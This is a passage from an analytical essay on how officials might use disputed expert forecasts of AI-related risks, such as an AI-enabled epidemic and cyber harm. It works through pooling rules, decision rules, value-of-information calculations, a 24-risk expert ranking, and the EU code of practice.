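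Contrary to the essay's claim, an institute could therefore detect habitual overestimation of rare events by asking hundreds of questions about unlikely events. But it couldn't find hundreds of events that resemble losing control of a superintelligent machine, and Ines might overestimate dam failures and still be right about AI. The objection about tail risks thus depends on the objection about reference classes, which is the stronger of the two.

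The essay also argues that scoring pushes forecasters upwards, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% to something that happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates should report the high end. But in the long run the best report is the mean of her beliefs. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the mean is about 0.5%, which looks high next to 0.01% but is the fair price for a bet. Some tournament participants answered zero despite the penalty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that most of these came from superforecasters. No evidence can move a forecast of zero, because any likelihood ratio multiplied by zero is zero.

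Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that several kinds of selection also inflate the estimates. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Little evidence comes in to correct the views people brought with them.

### Replies to the argument

Some critics argue that any event can have a probability. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. The principle was once in dispute, and *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability". The IARPA tournaments of 2011 to 2015 answered him well. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes their purpose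 as finding out how to predict unique events better, and skilled people did so. But this reply doesn't address the argument of Kapoor's essay, which accepts the principle and disputes the quality of one set of estimates. The tournaments asked about events that would be settled fairly soon, mostly with probabilities that a few hundred questions can test.

Hickman (2024) makes a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She has a stake in forecasting, having worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then Metaculus. Her main point is that everybody who takes a position on AI makes a forecast, including the essay's writers when they argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. This is also the main argument for elicitation in general.

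One of her examples shows the benefit, though not in the way she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers can't all be right, because the attack alone would contribute 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that such an attack would make them "more concerned", nobody could have found the mistake.

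Hickman also values watching a forecast change. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance on 15 December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. During the same weeks, newspapers and magazines contradicted one another. However, this is a single success chosen by an employee of the site, and troop movements gave the forecasters new evidence almost daily. Forecasters get far less new evidence about extinction from AI, though they get plenty about dangerous capabilities.

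Commenting on the AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can say that it is too small to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this in a footnote, where they place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. Someone with exactly the same evidence could instead require developers to show that their products are safe.

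The essay's case against precise extinction estimates still holds despite these replies. An official would be mistaken to treat 3% as a measurement, like an accident rate. But the replies do undermine the inference that unreliable numbers should be left out, because the alternative is an unstated number that is no more reliable.

### How much of this applies to a 2028 epidemic?

A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is closer to past experience than extinction by AI, because laboratory accidents and attempted attacks are both on record. Natural outbreaks come in every size, so epidemiologists can estimate how often a small outbreak grows into a large one, much as astronomers extrapolate from small impacts. Forecasters can therefore find a reference class for accidental releases. For attacks by people who could not have succeeded without an LLM, they have only failed attempts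 to study, so the essay's complaint applies almost fully.

Theory can also provide a partial check. Righetti's model of bioterrorism has explicit assumptions, some of which can be measured. Active Site's laboratory trial measured something close to one of them, the share of novices who can do the work, but no experiment can measure how many people would attempt an attack.

The deadline answers the objections that nobody will be alive to settle the forecast and that settling it takes a century, but it helps little with scoring, because one quiet year shifts the odds between the panels' forecasts by a factor of only 1.012. Organisers could collect the 247 quiet years faster by asking the same panels about 50 other unlikely events for five years, provided that the events were independent and the panels disagreed about them to the same degree. This would show whether a panel tends to exaggerate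 small risks, but not whether its members understand viruses.

Narrowing the question did not bring experts' forecasts closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey on biology, the upper quartile was 200 times the lower one, compared with 48 times for the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100. Selection also affects both kinds of question, since few of the invited experts completed the 2025 biosecurity study.

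Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that a forecast of a disaster depends on the precautions people are expected to take, however rare the disaster is. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to divert it, so an honest forecast of the impact would be lower than the chance of impact if nobody acted. An official who cancelled the diversion because the forecast was low would make the forecast wrong. The reader thought this problem was fatal to forecasts of AI extinction, because making AI do what its users want is part of building a product, and nobody can describe a world without such precautions. For an epidemic, the precautions are specific enough to name. A panel can estimate the risk with and without mandatory screening of DNA orders, as the 2025 study attempted, so readers can see which precautions a forecast assumes.

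Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of milestones, meaning progress on benchmarks or effects on the economy, if the question clearly defines what counts as an answer. Much of an epidemic forecast consists of such milestones. By the end of 2028, readers will be able to look up how many DNA suppliers screen their orders, whether open-weight models still match the best virologists, and, if somebody pays for a repeat of Active Site's trial, how many novices finish the core tasks. A panel that gives the epidemic a 0.3% probability could state its probabilities for each of these at the same time. If those forecasts proved wrong, readers would have a reason to doubt the 0.3% long before the 247 years had passed.

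## How should disagreement among experts affect which risks come first?

An official setting this year's budget can't wait to find out whose forecasts of rare events were right. Suppose she asks five experts for the yearly probability of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, and they answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey on biology varied about as widely.

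### Three ways to pool five answers

The expected number of deaths per year is the probability times 100,000. It depends heavily on how the official combines the five answers:

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.24% | 240 |
| Median | 0.3% | 300 |
| Mean | 1.28% | 1,280 |

To get the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

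The argument for the mean is that the experts may hold rival theories, one of which is right. If each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall risk is 1.28%. The mean also keeps sums consistent. If each expert splits the risk into accidents and deliberate attacks, the means for the two parts add up to the mean for the total, which the other two rules don't guarantee. But a single high estimate can dominate the mean. The expert who said 5% contributes 78% of the result, and if she had said 10%, the mean would have risen to 2.28%.

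The median keeps a single extreme answer from skewing the result, but it would stay at 0.3% even if the two most worried experts both said 50%, and an official should probably want to know that.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who differ by factors of ten, because it treats "ten times more likely" and "ten times less likely" as equally large differences. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If a laboratory result multiplies every expert's odds by five, it multiplies the pooled odds by five too. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters. Updating each expert and then averaging gives 5.5%, while averaging and then updating gives 6.1%.

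However, very low answers strongly affect the geometric mean. If the least worried expert said 0.00005% instead of 0.005%, the pooled probability would fall from 0.24% to 0.10%, although no record could show which answer was more accurate. A single answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero, and a few participants in the persuasion tournament gave that answer.

The best way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they differ. If the experts have the same evidence and each answer is the truth multiplied or divided by some random error, the median and the geometric mean will usually be closer to the truth. If they disagree about how the world works, the mean gives the expected number of deaths. Most panels on AI seem closer to the second case, so the mean is probably the right starting point for estimating deaths, provided the official asks the most worried expert to explain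 her answer.

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions could improve on all three rules. If the expert who estimated 5% did badly on those questions and gets 5% of the weight, with the rest shared equally among the others, the weighted mean is 0.58%, or about 580 deaths a year. Her estimate still accounts for over two-fifths of that.

Published panels combine experts' answers in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. SaferAI's cyber simulation picks an expert at random for each draw, so its average loss is a mean across the experts. One panel may seem more alarmed than another partly because it reports a mean and the other a median. An organiser can prevent this confusion by publishing every expert's answer along with the pooled figure.

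### Four responses to the same disagreement

Suppose the official can choose between two measures against the epidemic. A light measure would halve the risk, but she considers its downsides as bad as 20 deaths a year. A strict one would cut the risk by nine-tenths, with downsides as bad as 500 deaths a year. The table shows the net benefit of each measure, in deaths avoided per year, if a given expert is right.

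| Yearly probability | Expected deaths | Light measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | −17.5 | −495.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | −410 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 130 | −230 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 480 | 400 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,480 | 4,000 |
| Mean of the five (1.28%) | 1,281 | 620.5 | 652.9 |

One approach is to pool the experts' answers and choose the measure with the highest expected value. If the probabilities are right, this saves the most lives over many decisions. In this case, the strict measure wins narrowly using the mean, while the light measure wins easily using the median. But four of the five experts prefer the light measure, so the strict measure wins under the mean only because of the fifth expert's estimate. If she had said 4.5% instead of 5%, the light measure would have won.

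**An official can keep the experts' full range of estimates and choose a measure that holds up across it.** The light measure is worth having if any of the four more worried experts is right, and it wastes little if the least worried expert is right, so the official doesn't have to decide whom to believe. But "holds up" can mean several things. Some analysts would minimise the largest regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The light measure's largest regret is 1,520 deaths, if the 5% expert is right. The strict measure's is 495.5, if the 0.005% expert is right, so this version of the rule favours the strict measure. The range also depends on whom the organisers invited, and a sixth expert who said 20% would widen it.

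**Taking precautions against the worst credible view** also favours the strict measure. The argument for it is that a government can repeal an unnecessary rule, but nobody can undo an epidemic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the milder proposal that thresholds include a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The main objection to relying on the worst credible view is that somebody has to decide which views are credible, and an expert who knows that the highest estimate will be used has a reason to exaggerate. Precautions can also cause harm. For example, restricting a model that helps criminals find software flaws may keep it from the people who repair them.

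Precaution makes most sense when the harm is permanent and the precaution can be reversed. A developer that holds back a model's weights for six months can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

**Funding research to reduce the disagreement.** If the official knew which of the five experts was right, she would do nothing if it was the least worried, take the strict measure if it was the most worried, and take the light measure otherwise. Her average net benefit would rise from 653 to 928 deaths avoided a year. A study could therefore be worth at most about 275 deaths avoided a year to her, and most would be worth far less because they would settle only part of the question.

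### When is an answer worth paying for?

A simpler example shows how to calculate the value of a study. A safeguard costs the equivalent of 300 deaths, and experts are evenly split on whether it will save 1,000 lives or 50.

If the official acts now, the safeguard saves 525 lives on average, for a net benefit of 525 − 300 = 225. If she learns the answer first, she adopts the safeguard only when it saves 1,000 lives, for a net benefit of 700. That happens half the time, so her average net benefit is 350. Learning the answer first is therefore worth 350 − 225 = 125 lives, because half the time it spares her a net loss of 250.

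Real trials make mistakes, which quickly reduces their value. Suppose a trial is right 80% of the time. If it favours the safeguard, the expected saving is 810 lives, and she adopts it. If it doesn't, the expected saving is 240, less than the cost, and she declines. Her average net benefit is 255, so the trial is worth only 30 lives. A trial that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because even after an unfavourable result the expected saving would be 335 lives, still more than the cost, and she would adopt the safeguard anyway. The trial needs to be right at least 74% of the time to be useful to her.

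If all these figures are yearly and a perfectly accurate trial takes a year, an official who waits for the result fails to save 225 lives that year and saves 125 more in each later year. She needs nearly two more years to make up the loss. If she can withdraw the safeguard later, she does better to adopt it now and run the trial while it is in place.

A study is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change a decision. Suppose the safeguard cost the equivalent of 20 deaths. It would be worth adopting whether it saved 1,000 lives or 50, so finding out which estimate was right would be worth nothing to the official, however much the experts disagreed. The 2023 study of AI sceptics and worried researchers measured how much uncertainty each question would remove, which helps in understanding a dispute, but an official with a budget needs to know which disputes affect her decision.

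Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model can direct testing towards the largest sources of uncertainty. That is a good start, but tests may not be able to reduce the largest uncertainty. Specialists disagree a great deal about how many people would try to start an epidemic or join a ransomware gang if AI made it easier, and no trial can measure that in advance. They also disagree about how much the newest LLMs help people who have a biology degree, and about whether an LLM that solves hacking puzzles also helps people break into a realistic network. Trials can measure both, and both affect decisions about safeguards.

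Much of the testing effort goes where testing is easiest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that most evaluations of biological risk measure how well a model supplies information. The later, physical stages of an attack could have the most serious consequences, but they lack agreed AI evaluations. Researchers can't safely run trials of some of those stages, so experts will probably keep disagreeing about them.

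Some measures need not wait for experts to resolve their disagreements. Screening orders for genetic material is a good example because it hinders attackers whether or not they use AI. The 2025 biosecurity panel expected the risk to fall by about two-thirds if governments required screening and AI companies protected their models. Another laboratory trial might show that the benefit is larger or smaller than the panel thought, but it would probably not reverse the decision to require screening unless screening turned out to be expensive. The official can find out by asking suppliers what it costs to check an order.

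Experts who disagree about how large the risks are may still agree about what to do. In a survey covered by *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), over 60% of experts agreed with three measures in all four risk areas that it asked about:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information;
- having outside auditors examine a model before release;
- assessing the risks before release.

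All three also produce evidence that could narrow the disagreement later. But agreement that a measure is good doesn't show that it is worth its cost, and experts who don't pay for an audit may approve of it too easily.

### What a ranking of 24 risks leaves out

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the 272-expert study described earlier, a Delphi exercise whose results could be read as a list of priorities. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual" and one in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the panel's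 mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe for four of the highest-ranked risks.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The severity scores are practically tied, so the order of the four means little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competition.

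Pooling also matters here because the figures are means, and although most experts thought substantial harm was likely, their probabilities for a catastrophe differed sharply. Experts rated only the risks they knew, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. If specialists in weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than specialists in misinformation, weapons will rank higher for that reason alone.

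When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, the answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this list but twentieth in severity.

A ranking by size also doesn't show an official where the next million dollars will reduce harm most. Competition between developers has the lowest remaining risk in the table but one of the largest reductions. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger reductions may just reflect a higher starting point. They did not ask what the measures would cost or how well each would work, so they don't offer the list as a cost-benefit ranking.

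The same problem arises when officials compare AI with other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much of the risk of a global catastrophe this century each panellist attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds if AI progresses rapidly and 30% if it progresses slowly. An official dividing money between reducing risks from AI and, for example, from nuclear weapons therefore needs a view on how fast AI will progress and on where the next dollar would do more good.

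### Guesses beside counted losses

The study's definition of a catastrophe shows how hard it is to put estimated and counted harms on one scale. The definition initially included any financial loss above $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion after pilot tests, because some of the risks were already estimated to cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. Under the first definition, those risks would have had a near-100% probability of causing a catastrophe.

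Suppose the official must decide whether the epidemic or online fraud deserves more attention. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025. To compare the two, she needs a monetary value for preventing a death, for which she uses $10 million as an illustration, and an average death toll for the epidemic. She might use 100,000 deaths, the threshold in many of the panels' questions, but an epidemic that passes that threshold could kill far more people. Righetti's estimates of expected deaths imply an average of about 1.4 million. The table shows the expected yearly loss from the epidemic.

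| Average death toll | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | $13 billion |
| 1.4 million | $34 billion | $42 billion | $179 billion |

Under every pooling rule, fraud is the larger problem with the lower death toll and the epidemic is larger with the higher one. The pooling rule changes the result about fivefold and the death toll changes it fourteenfold, so experts who debate only the probability would overlook the death toll, which matters more.

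Fraud losses are also more uncertain than they appear, because the FBI's count covers only what victims report, and most of those victims live in one country, whereas the epidemic's toll is worldwide. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's total as a lower bound. They estimate the global harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. Even the most alarming figure in the table looks smaller next to $500 billion. So a counted loss can also mislead if the count covers only part of the harm.

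Their estimate of AI's effect looks more precise than it is. They calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to the public without strong controls, would cause $67.90 billion of extra cyber harm a year. That figure is proportional to the $500 billion estimate, and across that estimate's confidence interval it would run from about $14 billion to $136 billion. This range leaves out any doubt about their other inputs, which they describe as their own illustrative assumptions.

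Anterola and colleagues handle this uncertainty well by separating the conclusions that hold despite it from those that don't. They compare the harm with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, borrowed loosely from Californian law, which applies the figure to single incidents. The harm from public access exceeds the benchmark even at the bottom of the range. Accounting for defenders' use of AI doesn't change this. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other common crime, where defenders may use AI just as effectively, but even if they cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain. But whether access for vetted customers would be acceptable depends on the inputs. Its estimated harm is below the benchmark at the bottom and middle of the range, and within a factor of two of it near the top. An official could act on the conclusion about public access now and pay for audits to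 settle the one about vetted customers.

For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number because the evidence is too thin. That is honest, but if a budget table lists cyber risk at $68 billion and leaves biological risk blank, somebody may read the blank as zero. The official would do better to enter the range of the experts' answers, marked as a judgement, next to the cyber figure and its own range. If the two ranges overlap, she doesn't know which risk is larger, and should decide by what each measure costs, what it achieves and whether she can reverse it.

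Adding up expected losses also leaves out how the harm is distributed. Millions of small frauds and the collapse of one hospital system might have the same expected loss, but a society can absorb the frauds more easily. Whether to give the collapse extra weight is a question of values, and experts in malware or virology have no special authority over it.

### What regulators and companies do with the estimates

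The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows companies to use expert judgement but gives little guidance on how. The text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that estimate a systemic risk to gather information about it from sources other than tests of the model. It suggests eight methods, including expert interviews or panels and forecasts of general trends. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". The measures on estimating and accepting risks don't specify how to pool experts' estimates, so two companies could consult the same five experts and one could report 0.24% while the other reports 1.28%.

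The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may take into account surveys and forecasts made together with other companies. The European Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed such forecasts, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A pooled date can be the wrong one to plan with. If five companies expect to reach a tier in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months, the median is 18 months, but a regulator has to be ready for the first company in six.

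The code's treatment of uncertainty is closer to the precautionary response than to pooling. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data can't yet fully assess, and it requires companies to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the limits of the assessment, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that relied on experts' forecasts of AI progress in biology would therefore have to allow for the error of the panel that expected LLMs to match the best virologists only after 2030.

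*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The developer describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Capability thresholds are practical because a test can show whether a model has crossed one. But whoever chose the threshold had to judge how dangerous that capability was, so disagreement among experts affects the choice of threshold but isn't visible in it.

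Supporters of numerical risk thresholds point to aviation. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a claim by testing parts and counting faults, but an AI regulator would have to rely much more on experts. If the limit were 0.5% a year, the epidemic risk would be acceptable by the five experts' median estimate but unacceptable by their mean. The regulator would need to fix the pooling rule, the choice of panel and the treatment of extreme answers before seeing any estimates. Otherwise, a company could choose whichever rule let it pass.

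Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that avoids this difficulty. Enhanced safeguards would apply once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network with a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The threshold doesn't depend on the $67.90 billion estimate, so people who reject the estimate can still accept the threshold.

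The number of attempts matters more than the proposal's statistical rule suggests. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and a single success is enough to meet it. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, so a regulator would need about 60 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success.

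SaferAI defends publishing the exact numbers from its cyber models, though it advises against basing decisions on them. Murray and colleagues argue that specific figures let experts pinpoint where they disagree. Comparisons between the figures are most trustworthy within one scenario, such as the loss from a type of ransomware with and without AI. If the researchers counted twice as many gangs as there are, both loss estimates would be double the correct value, but their ratio would still be right. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because each scenario has its own baseline. A defender choosing between ransomware and fraud relies on two baselines, and changing the source for a single input doubled one of them.
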